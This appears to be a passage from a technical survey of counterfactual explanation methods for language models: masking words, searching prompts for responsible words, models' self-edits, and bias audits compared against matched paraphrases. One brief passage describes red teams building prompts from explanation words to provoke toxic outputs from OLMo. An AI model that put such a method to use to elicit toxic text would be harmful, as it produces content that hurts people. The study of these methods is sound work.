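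In tests on classifiers of film reviews, this method gave words that people had labelled neutral an average score of 0.053, against 0.175 for replacement by padding. Of the words labelled positive in positive reviews, 72% were among the ten highest-scoring tokens, against 64% with padding. A third test replaced the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. The new method did slightly better, but this test favours it because both the test and the method use the same kind of replacement.

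Averaging always gives a low score to a word that BERT can guess from its context, because the original word is one of the candidates. If BERT gives "time" a likelihood of 0.95 after "The film was a waste of", replacing it can change the average by at most 0.05, even if the classifier bases its whole decision on that word.

### Questions reduced to nonsense

Feng and colleagues tested leave-one-out scores by repeatedly deleting the word scored least important and recalculating the scores, stopping when one more deletion would change the model's answer. One would expect the remaining words to be the essential ones.

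One of their models answered questions about a paragraph. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly picked out his Colorado Springs experiments with confidence 0.78. When the procedure cut the question to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with confidence 0.91. On average, the procedure left about two words of each question in this task, and one or two words of each sentence in a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

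The answers stay the same by design, but the researchers were surprised by how little text the models needed and how confident they remained. People scored 32 out of 100 on the reduced questions about paragraphs, compared with 81 on the full questions. Asked to choose between a reduced text and one with words deleted at random, they picked each about half the time.

In a longer example, a paragraph says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, trained before the Super Bowl, and the question asks where the Broncos did. The first word removed is "Broncos". The question then no longer makes sense, but the model's confidence stays at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than to the importance score. They argue that the model did ignore the team's name, and that the word's low score correctly reflects this.

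Other cases suggest that the scores themselves are unreliable. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, deleting one supposedly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A leave-one-out score therefore applies only to one exact wording and can change completely when that wording changes slightly.

Feng and colleagues attribute the nonsense mainly to the models' overconfidence, since nobody had trained them to be unsure about fragments. When they trained the models further to give uncertain answers on reduced texts, accuracy on normal questions hardly changed, and the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5 words.

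### Inputs unlike the training data

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) criticise as too weak the usual argument against basing explanations on texts unlike anything the model saw in training. The argument is that one can't tell whether a drop in confidence comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the text. They reply that there is no such ambiguity for a given trained model, because replacing the word changed that model's output.

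Their own objection is that an importance score may not reflect what the model learned from its data, even though people expect it to. Suppose somebody trains a classifier on single words labelled positive or negative, then explains its decisions by masking the word. Every masked text is the same lone mask. The classifier never saw that mask in training, so its output there depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. Two copies that learned the same thing about "superb" could then give the word different scores.

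Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy, assuming that a model is more accurate on more familiar input. The two best methods were replacing words with the special mask token and using a setting that stops the network from processing them. Deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.7 points more than the best method did. Replacing the words' internal codes with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did.

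Averaging over plausible replacements, the solution Kim and colleagues had proposed, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Two things partly explain the conflict with their results. Kim and colleagues replaced at most a fifth of the words in their test, because BERT guesses badly with little context. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how strange the altered text is when BERT chooses the replacements. If BERT fills a gap in a negative review with "wonderful", the classifier may be right to change its answer.

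Hase and colleagues propose training the model on texts with missing words, keeping the original labels. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods, but lowered accuracy on normal texts by 0.7 points. It also made the models harder to explain by the usual measures. Removing the supposedly most important words often lowered confidence much less than before, so part of the apparent success of earlier explanations had come from models overreacting to unusual input. The method requires training the model oneself, so it can't be used to explain an existing commercial model.

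All these experiments used classifiers built for a single task. Large language models are trained on many forms, quizzes and unfinished sentences, so a prompt with a gap probably differs less from their training data. Still, more recent tests on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 show that gaps are not harmless.

### Edits that leave a proper sentence

Having a second language model write the edit can avoid fragments. MiCE, a tool from the early 2020s, masks part of a text, has a language model fill the gaps with words that suit a different label, and searches for the smallest edit that changes the classifier's output. Polyjuice, from 2021, is a version of GPT-2 trained to write variations of a sentence on command, for example by negating it or deleting part of it. The results usually read well, but they reflect which changes are probable under the second model.

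Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Analysis of LLMs using Meaningful Counterfactuals*, object that edits of a fixed kind, such as negations, only help answer questions about that kind of change. They want counterfactuals to be "meaningful and comparable" because a person has to compare the edited text with the original and draw a conclusion. For them, a meaningful counterfactual must be grammatical, and a comparable one must keep the original sentence's structure.

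Their program does this with grammar instead of a second writer. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), a revised account of the work, gives the example "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck." A parser first works out which word depends on which. "Neck" depends on "in", and neither makes sense without the other, so they form one segment. "Intense" can be removed without harming the sentence, so it forms its own segment. The sentence has seven segments, including a placeholder for "and".

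Three rules then determine which combinations make a sentence. If a segment is removed, everything that depends on it must be removed too, so "in the neck" can't stay without "pain". If a segment stays, the parts it requires must also stay. If the "and" placeholder stays, at least one of the things it joins must stay.

The program produced about 46 shortened versions of each of 5,000 sentences from medicine, law, finance, education and news. A grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of these versions. Polyjuice took over an hour per sentence to produce as many. However, the versions need to be more than grammatical, and a grammar checker does not flag a sentence whose meaning has changed because "not" was deleted.

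Cheng and colleagues demonstrate the method on a medical exam question that GPT-3.5 answered correctly. A woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has burning upon urination, and the right treatment is the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. Their program made many shortened versions of the question and ran each five times. Removing "burning upon urination" lowered the share of correct answers most, which makes medical sense. But in 20 versions that kept both the symptom and the stage of pregnancy, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer less than half the time. Feng and colleagues had found the opposite problem in their models, which kept their answer after the essential words were removed.

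Some of these 20 cases may be due to chance. If the model's true accuracy on a version of the question is 70%, there is still a 16% chance that it answers correctly in fewer than three of five runs.

Replacing the stage of pregnancy revealed more than removing it, because removal can only show that the phrase affects the answer, while a well-chosen replacement tests whether the model draws the right conclusion from it. Patients close to giving birth shouldn't take nitrofurantoin, so the answer should change if "22 weeks" becomes "38 weeks". GPT-3.5 recommended the drug less often after this change, but in some versions it still recommended it more than half the time.

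### Searching a prompt for the words responsible

These methods score words one at a time or average over many combinations. Goethals and colleagues instead look for the words whose removal is enough to change the model's behaviour. They combine their output classifier's verdicts over many runs into one score, such as the share of toxic outputs, and set a threshold below which the behaviour counts as gone. The search works as follows:

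1. Divide the prompt into elements, such as words or sentences.
2. Run the original prompt several times and calculate the score. If it doesn't exceed the threshold, there is nothing to explain, and the search ends.
3. Replace one element with underscores, run the edited prompt the same number of times, and calculate the score again. Do this for every element.
4. Go through the elements from the lowest new score to the highest. Each one whose masking brought the score below the threshold is an explanation by itself.
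5. Combine the remaining elements into pairs, then larger sets, starting with those whose members had the lowest scores. Mask each set, run the prompt again, and keep the set if the score falls below the threshold. Discard all larger sets that contain it.
6. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

The explanations are meant to be irreducible, which means that masking only some of the words in an explanation would not change the model's output. They need not be the shortest possible. A prompt can have one explanation of a single word and another of three words, provided that masking only one or two of those three doesn't change the output.

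Testing sets of words matters because words in a prompt can overlap in meaning. If a prompt asks for "a sad, gloomy tale", masking either adjective alone may change little because the other remains. Leave-one-out would then score both words near zero, but the search can find them as a pair. The search can require many runs, since a prompt of 17 words has 136 pairs and 680 sets of three, and each needs its own batch of outputs.

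### A horrible story about a dog

Goethals and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", which they gave to GPT-2 one hundred times. A sentiment classifier scored each story, with negative numbers for negative sentiment. Most scores were negative, and so was their average, but some were positive.

They therefore chose to explain why the average was below zero, not why any one story was negative. The prompt has eight words, so testing each one takes 800 more stories, 100 for each version of the prompt. As expected, the explanation is that the average rises above zero without "horrible".

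GPT-2 still wrote a good number of negative stories after that change. Someone who wanted very negative stories to become rare would have to set a different threshold, and might get another explanation or none. The score and threshold are part of the question, so two people who choose different ones can get different explanations of the same prompt without either being wrong.

The explanation also doesn't show users what to write instead. Leaving out "horrible" is little help to someone who wants a horrible story, and Goethals and colleagues don't know whether GPT-2 could write such a story without negative sentiment.

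### Headlines, toxic text and long stories

Their case studies used Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, and OLMo-2-0425-1B, a small open model from 2025. In the first case study, the models continued news headlines, and a classifier labelled each story as left, centre or right. The researchers arbitrarily chose to explain right-leaning stories. They ran each prompt ten times and used a threshold of five.

The headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" led to right-leaning stories in eight of ten runs with each model. Masking "RFK" reduced the count to three with Llama. With OLMo, masking "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced it to zero, and masking "to" reduced it to one.

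To see whether such words matter elsewhere, Goethals and colleagues picked 100 new headlines containing many of the 20 words that appeared most consistently in explanations. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Part of this gap may be due to subject, because headlines that mention Trump or Netanyahu are more often about politics. When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the share fell to 31.4%. The subject was the same, so the wording itself seems to have had an effect. They didn't also try synonyms for other words in the same headlines, which would have shown how much any rewording changes the share.

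The second study looked for rare toxic outputs. It ran each prompt 100 times and counted the behaviour as gone if fewer than five outputs were toxic. One prompt, about a call to fly the Confederate flag, led to nine toxic outputs with Llama and six with OLMo. Masking the first word, "Under", reduced Llama's count to zero.

Goethals and colleagues suggest that explanations could help red teams, who try to provoke bad behaviour before a model's release. Prompts built from five words drawn at random from the explanations made OLMo toxic 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for words from the most toxic prompts in general. The difference has a standard error of about two percentage points, given 100 prompts of each kind and the spread they report, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations helped. Both figures are well above the 0.6% for ordinary prompts from the same collection.

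In the third study, the elements were whole sentences in long story prompts, and explanations averaged just over two sentences. Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations lowered the negative sentiment of OLMo's stories from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement came from paraphrasing itself. The researchers note that GPT-4o mini, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the text more cheerful, and that nearly a third of the randomly chosen sentences were also in an explanation.

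### What a blank leaves unresolved

Masking "to" may appear to turn a right-leaning story into a neutral one only by chance. If a ten-word headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time and masking has no effect, each masked version still has a 17% chance of producing fewer than five right-leaning stories in ten runs. On average, one or two words would then count as explanations even though masking them changed nothing. The algorithm also reports the lowest scores first, which favours words that scored low by chance. However, a fall to one right-leaning story in ten runs is much less likely to be chance, with a probability of about 0.2% for each word.

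The toxicity study has more runs but a lower threshold. If a prompt produces toxic output 6% of the time, 100 runs have a 28% chance of containing fewer than five toxic outputs. A simple safeguard would be to retest each explanation with new samples before reporting it, and to rerun the unchanged prompt too.

The other possible cause is the blank itself. Goethals and colleagues prefer underscores to deletion because underscores show that something is there but hidden, which is information the original prompt didn't contain. A headline with a gap looks like a quiz or a form, and a model that continues it as one will write something other than a partisan news story. Masking "to" may have had this effect on OLMo, since the word has no political content. The researchers report that the models' own mask tokens gave similar results, but that only compares one kind of blank with another. To test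 the effect of the blank, one could insert it between two words without hiding anything. If the share of right-leaning stories also fell, the blank would be responsible.

Even without these problems, masking compares a prompt that contains a word with one that leaves it out, and users rarely face that choice. They usually choose between two wordings, which requires comparing paraphrases, or between two facts, as with the 22 and 38 weeks.

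Finally, a search over the prompt can only find causes in the prompt. If a model leans to the right regardless of the prompt, masking words will not bring its score below the threshold, and the search returns nothing. Goethals and colleagues point out that an empty result is still informative, because it suggests the cause lies in the model.

### Asking the model for its own edit

Asking the model which change to the prompt would have changed its answer takes much less computation. The researcher can then test the change by giving the edited prompt to the model in a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) did this with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*

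In one example, Llama 3.1 70B solved a problem about a box of sweets. The box starts with two pounds of jelly beans. Brownies triple the weight, another two pounds are added, and gummy worms then double the total to 16 pounds. Asked to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the initial two pounds to three. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26. Changing the initial weight to three and a half pounds would have given 25.

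On such problems, between 0% and 13% of the edits led to the intended answer. This partly reflects weak arithmetic, because the models had to answer without writing out their steps. On film reviews, six of the seven models changed their own verdict in at least 84% of cases, but their edits amounted to between 42% and 76% of the text's length. Telling a model to identify the decisive words first and change only those didn't reliably help. With Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered the success rate on yes-or-no decisions about people from 90% to 47%.

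The test must be run in a new conversation. When the earlier exchange was still in context, the success rate of Mistral Small 24B on the arithmetic problems rose from 0% to 86%, because that exchange included the answer the model was supposed to give.

Edit distance measures how large an edit is, but not whether a smaller one would have been enough to change the model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this for decisions with only two to four inputs, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns over 50,000 dollars. They asked each model about every possible combination of inputs, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they could find the smallest change that would flip any answer.

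The seven models tested included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When asked only for a change that would flip the answer, o3 succeeded every time, but its edits went further than necessary, by 16%, 42% and 50% of the greatest possible distance on the three tasks. When it had to edit a house's features to raise its value above 1.5 million dollars, it often chose the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an edit shows only that the model gives bigger houses higher values.

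When asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made edits too small to change their answers. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. The edits that worked were close to the minimum, mostly because the original cases were already near the decision boundary. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two explanations for the failed edits: a boundary too unstable to find and difficulty measuring distance. When they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. The reasoning models could also pick the closest of four cases almost without error. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters, they found no attempt to predict its own answer. The traces treated the decision as that of another model,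 whose boundary was unknown. Instructions to predict its own answers raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%.

They suspect that training doesn't reward models for learning how they would answer in another conversation. The seven models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for 2026 models. However, the more capable of the seven weren't consistently better at this task.

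A user who can run the model can check its explanations directly. Since o3's large edits always changed the answer, the user could start with one of them and look for a smaller edit that also works. They could restore the original number of bedrooms, ask again in a new conversation, and keep undoing parts of the edit for as long as the answer stays flipped.

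## Separating the effect of a change from the effect of rewording

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's sex in 919 multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA collection, leaving the symptoms the same. They had first removed every question in which sex mattered to the diagnosis. A small 2025 model, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1, changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When the researchers left the patient's sex alone and reworded one sentence instead, the model changed its answer almost as often, in 14.1% of cases, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show that the model is biased.

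A gap of 0.8 percentage points could easily arise by chance. A larger, 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama changed fewer answers: 7.4% after the swap and 6.0% after rewording. That gap was statistically significant but amounts to only about 13 of the 919 questions.

### Why a one-word swap makes two changes

Replacing "male" with "female" changes both the patient's sex and the wording. The edit is well defined as a replacement of tokens, but it doesn't show which of the two changes produced the new answer. Changing the pronouns, using a woman's name or adding the line "patient gender: female" would also make the patient female, and each could affect the model differently.

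Epidemiologists have the same problem with compound treatments, which come in several versions. Suppose a study asks whether exercise relieves back pain, and some participants swim while others lift weights. If swimming would help a certain patient and weightlifting would hurt her, exercise has no single effect on her. In 2009 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele named the assumption that rules this out "treatment variation irrelevance". Under this assumption, a person's outcome would be the same whichever version of the treatment they received. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, the versions can differ as long as the differences do not meaningfully change the effect.

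With language models, the differences often matter. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask GPT-5.2 and two small open models for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated that the user was Black or white through a first name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation. For a fourth cue, they rewrote the question in African American English and compared it with the standard version. For each prompt, they measured how far the cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without the cue.

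These shifts were nearly the same for Black and white users given the same type of cue, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.66 for users of the same race given different types of cue. The format may explain part of the 0.98 correlation, because names and explicit statements both appeared in an added line labelled as the model's memory, and that line could affect answers whatever it contains.

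More worryingly, the choice of cue can reverse a conclusion about racial bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An auditor who used a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about a third of the time. OLMo 2, one of the small models, never predicted that a person writing in African American English was Black, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed that of the other two models. Wording can therefore create an apparent effect of race even when the model shows no sign of having inferred the user's race.

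Epidemiologists have proposed three responses to compound treatments. One can define the treatment so narrowly that its versions no longer differ in effect, test many versions and check that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of the third, comparing the average change after a targeted edit with the average change after a paraphrase that leaves the attribute unchanged.

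### Matching the size of the paraphrase

Comparing a targeted change with a paraphrase is only fair if the two edits are of similar size. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of the tokens in 100 descriptions of patients, and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home. The share of answers that changed rose from 6% for the lightest paraphrases to 14% for the heaviest. A mismatch in size would therefore make a gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens look harmless beside a heavy paraphrase, or a long rewrite look influential beside a light one.

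They therefore match each paraphrase to its targeted edit as follows:

1. Count the tokens that the targeted edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the number of tokens in the original.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase of the original that changes the same share of tokens.
3. Measure the result, report the figure back to GPT-5.2, and repeat up to 50 times until the share is within half a percentage point of the target.
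4. If no attempt comes close enough, keep the closest one that does not exceed the target.

In one case, the targeted edit changed a single token in a message from a woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes. The matched paraphrase also changed one token, from "somewhat" to "fairly" in the phrase "somewhat intense ache".

As a simpler comparison, the researchers also added an irrelevant sentence to the start of the original prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

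### Three ways to measure a change

The flip rate, the share of prompts for which the model's answer changes, is easy to understand but misses any change in probability that leaves the most likely answer the same. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes" and the prompt does not count as a flip, even though "no" has become three times as likely.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities directly. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions over answers before and after the edit, and let $M$ be their average. Then

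$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. When the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the average distribution gives "yes" 0.90 and "no" 0.10. The first sum is then 0.024 and the second 0.018, so the divergence, which is their average, is 0.021.

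Neither measure shows which way the answer moved, but log-odds can. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", so they are positive when "yes" is more likely.

| Probability of "yes" | Does the answer flip? | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | no | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | yes | 0.007 | −0.40 |

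The second change flips the answer but is smaller by both of the other measures.

A regression summarises the direction over many texts. Suppose half of a set of biographies describe men and half describe women, and we swap the gender in each. Let $d_i$ be +1 if the swap makes biography $i$ female and −1 if it makes it male. Let $\Delta_i$ be the log-odds of some answer after the swap minus the log-odds after the matched paraphrase. The model is

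$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \hat\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i \Delta_i.$$

If swaps to female change the log-odds by −0.6 on average and swaps to male change them by +0.4, the coefficient is −0.5. The remaining −0.1 affects both directions equally, so it cancels out.

### The paired test

Some prompts are sensitive to any edit. Suppose the divergences for three prompts are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.20 after a gender swap, and 0.02, 0.02 and 0.19 after a paraphrase. The third prompt dominates both averages but provides little evidence about the effect of gender, because both edits change the model's answer by about the same amount.

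Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the paraphrase's divergence from the swap's for each prompt, which here gives 0.01, −0.01 and 0.01. They then divide the average difference by its standard error, a measure of how much that average would vary by chance. If the result is large enough, they conclude that the swap changes answers more than rewording does. The flip rate has only one value for the whole set, so they estimate its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing prompts at random with replacement and recalculating the difference.

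### Gender and style in medical advice

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked four language models and 36 medical students whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should come to a clinic, and whether they needed tests or other resources. The researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the patient sound unsure with words like "maybe", or made the patient more expressive with words like "wow" and "really". They concluded that these edits influence language models more than they influence people.

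Yang and colleagues repeated the model half of this experiment with 100 patients on two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The four edits, three questions, two models and five measures gave 120 tests. With that many tests, some can appear significant by chance, so they divided the usual 5% threshold by 12 within each group of 12 tests. Only five tests passed, all for expressive language on the 8B model and none for swapping or removing gender. Expressive language raised the flip rate for the question about managing at home by 17 percentage points more than paraphrasing did.

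They also checked whether the edits had more effect than running the same prompt again. For each patient and question, they sampled ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the edited one, then compared the difference between the two sets with the difference after randomly shuffling the twenty answers between them. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had more effect than sampling alone would explain, but in 12 of those 14 it did not have significantly more effect than a paraphrase. Reusing the sampling noise, as Chatzi and colleagues do, would remove the randomness of sampling but not the effect of rewording.

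Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two tests are not perfectly comparable. The sampling test compares ten sampled answers per prompt. The paraphrase test uses the model's probabilities for some measures and a majority vote of three sampled answers for the others. It is also more demanding, because the edit has to have a larger effect than a paraphrase. Some of the 12 effects may have disappeared because of these differences.

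The re-analysis weakens the claim that the models respond to gender in particular, but it does not contradict the finding that irrelevant wording affects their advice, which Gourabathina and colleagues call "brittleness". It does not address the comparison with people, because the medical students did not receive the paraphrases.

That comparison is also flawed because Gourabathina and colleagues measured consistency by mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original text helps predict the answer to the edited one. Mutual information can't be high if nearly all answers are the same. A model that recommends tests for 99% of patients and never changes an answer has a mutual information of 0.056. A student who recommends tests for half of the patients and changes one answer in five has 0.19, so the student appears more consistent. The models in the study did give very lopsided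 answers, telling hardly any patients to manage at home and sending nearly all for tests.

### Checking that the test can find something

A test that finds so little might be too strict. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases with the 8B model and 96% with the 70B model, and every measure was significant. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. One measure was barely significant on the smaller model (p = 0.046), and the rest were not significant.

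The positive control produces about the largest effect an edit could have, so passing it doesn't show that the test can detect a modest bias. Simulations address this better by adding random shifts of known size to the models' real log-odds. Jensen–Shannon divergence reliably detected moderate effects, while the flip rate almost never detected them. When there was no effect, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

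### A consistent shift that rarely changes the answer

Bias in Bios provides a more realistic test. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, two models from 2025, 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked which profession each person had. Changing the gender in a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger one. Both effects are extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

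A shift of −0.5 in log-odds would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%. But the models were usually very confident, with log-odds typically 15 or 20 units from the average, so half a unit hardly ever changed the answer. With the larger model, the swap flipped only 0.7% more answers than paraphrasing did. Someone looking only at the flip rate could have concluded that the model was practically unbiased.

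The test measures how sensitive a model is to an attribute, not whether it should be sensitive, so the result does not show that the shift is unfair. More nurses than professors are women, so gender is some evidence about a person's profession.

### Discrimination in yes-or-no decisions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) studied Claude 2.0 with 70 decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. Each prompt gave the applicant's age, gender and race. Claude favoured applicants who were women, non-binary or not white, and was less favourable to those over 60. The dataset is called DiscrimEval.

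Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1. Changing a white applicant to a Black one raised the 70B model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. They compared 14 such changes with matched paraphrases, and none had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases. They describe this as a re-analysis on a different model, not a contradiction of the result for Claude.

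However, all of these tests ignored direction. Suppose the probability of "yes" starts at 50% in every scenario. Changing the applicant's race raises the log-odds by 0.5 every time, while paraphrasing raises them by 0.5 in half of the scenarios and lowers them by 0.5 in the other half. Both edits produce the same divergence in every scenario, so the paired test finds no difference. Yet changing the race raises the probability to 62% in every scenario, while paraphrasing leaves the average at 50%. Discrimination is a consistent advantage or disadvantage, so a consistent shift is the first thing an auditor looks for.

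Yang and colleagues did not use their regression here because each profile differs from a single reference person and there are no pairs of opposite swaps. One could still run a simpler signed test by subtracting the log-odds after the paraphrase from the log-odds after the change of race and averaging the differences over the 70 scenarios. Without that test, the result of 0 out of 14 shows that the changes were no larger than those from rewording, but not whether they were more consistent.

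Tamkin and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They rewrote their scenarios in several styles, including a formal list, an emotional plea and a sloppy message full of typos, and the effects kept the same direction in each. Random sensitivity to wording would be unlikely to favour the same groups every time. This is the second of the epidemiologists' three responses, which is to test whether an effect is stable across versions. The effects were less stable when the prompts conveyed race through names instead of explicit labels. They were much smaller, and the effect for Black applicants was no longer significant.

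### Race and pain treatment

Q-Pain, a 2021 dataset, contains 50 descriptions of patients in pain. Its creators used it to show that GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, was more likely to deny treatment to some groups, especially Asian men. Yang and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of eight groups and found five significant differences, whereas the original study found seven. In four of the five cases, paraphrasing the description also had a significant effect.

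This alone doesn't show that race had no effect of its own, since two edits can both have significant effects of different sizes. To compare the edits directly, the researchers ran a regression with paraphrases as the baseline and found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian men relative to white men. They found none in Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B either. But three of the five differences in GPT-2 came from comparing Asian men with Hispanic men, Black men or Asian women. The regression did not cover those pairs, so the evidence against the original finding is weaker there, even though that is where the finding was strongest.

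### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

The baseline works only if paraphrases preserve meaning. Even in one of the successful matches, "fairly intense" may suggest slightly more pain than "somewhat intense". For a longer edit to the same message, GPT-5.2 changed the woman's question from whether she should be worried to whether she should "consider this urgent". A model that then recommends a clinic visit has responded to new information. Yang and colleagues recognise that such changes inflate the baseline and make real effects harder to detect.

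Edits that change the same number of tokens can also differ in how important those tokens are. A gender swap changes pronouns and nouns that refer to the patient, while a paraphrase may change the description of the symptoms, and the answer should depend on the symptoms. The paraphrase could then have a larger effect per token than the rewording in the gender swap, and comparing the two would hide part of the effect of gender. A second baseline could change the patient in a way that shouldn't matter, such as replacing a name with another of the same gender and background. Making the patient a year older would also work, but the researchers used that edit only with the question about the patient's gender.

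Long edits can cause the opposite error. The expressive rewrites changed a median of 53% of the tokens, and some multiplied the length of the message. GPT-5.2 often couldn't write a paraphrase that differed that much from the original, so the baseline was sometimes too small. This may have exaggerated the effect of expressive language, the only edit with significant results, but probably only modestly, since half of those paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target amount of change.

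### What a null result leaves open

Even the MedQA comparison, with 919 questions, could have missed a small effect. The reported p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points for the 0.8-point gap. The data are therefore compatible with the change causing anything from 1.8 points fewer flips than paraphrasing to 3.4 points more. The MedPerturb tests used 100 patients and the DiscrimEval tests used 70 scenarios, so they could have missed larger effects.

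Small gaps can matter when a system makes many decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how 14 models treated job applicants of different races. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points. The models released from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or one of 0.4 to 3.0 points in favour of Black applicants. If a model gives different decisions to the two applicants in 10% of pairs, the standard error of the gap with 100 pairs is about 3 points, which is too large to detect any of these gaps. Reducing it to half a point would take 4,000 pairs.

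Other recent results are closer to those of Yang and colleagues. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions on applications that differed only by name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the audit's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated applications one at a time or ranked them against each other mattered about as much as the name.

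To tell a small bias from sensitivity to wording, one could write several paraphrases of each text and make the same swap in each. If the answer moves in the same direction in nearly all of them, incidental wording is an unlikely cause. This would also allow claims about individual texts, which a single paraphrase per text cannot support.

### Tests for open-ended answers

Jensen–Shannon divergence as used here requires the model's probabilities for a short list of answers. Many commercial services don't provide them, and for open-ended text there is no such list. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a test that needs only the generated text, a method that first appeared in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024). It works as follows:

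1. Generate the same number of answers to the original and the edited prompt.
2. Use a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings have similar vectors.
3. Calculate how similar the original answers are to each other, and how similar they are to the edited prompt's answers.
4. Measure the difference between these two sets of similarities.
5. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is approximately the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

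The second step means that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" count as nearly the same answer.

This test accounts for randomness in sampling, but its null hypothesis is that the edit changes nothing. With enough samples, a harmless paraphrase that slightly shifts the answers will also give a significant result. That suits Rauba and colleagues, who want to measure sensitivity to any change, including small grammatical ones. To support a claim about a particular attribute, one could also run the test on matched paraphrases and compare the effect sizes.

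*Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya, 2025) builds rewording into the null hypothesis. Its test allows for the differences among answers to a collection of prompts with the same meaning. For example, if rewordings of a question lead to "yes" between 60% and 75% of the time, rewording could explain a rate of 70% after an edit, but a rate of 90% would need another explanation. The analysis covers only answers with two options, and someone still has to decide which rewordings have the same meaning. If the collection includes both "somewhat intense" and "fairly intense", the test treats any difference between their answers as irrelevant.

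## Changing a concept instead of a word

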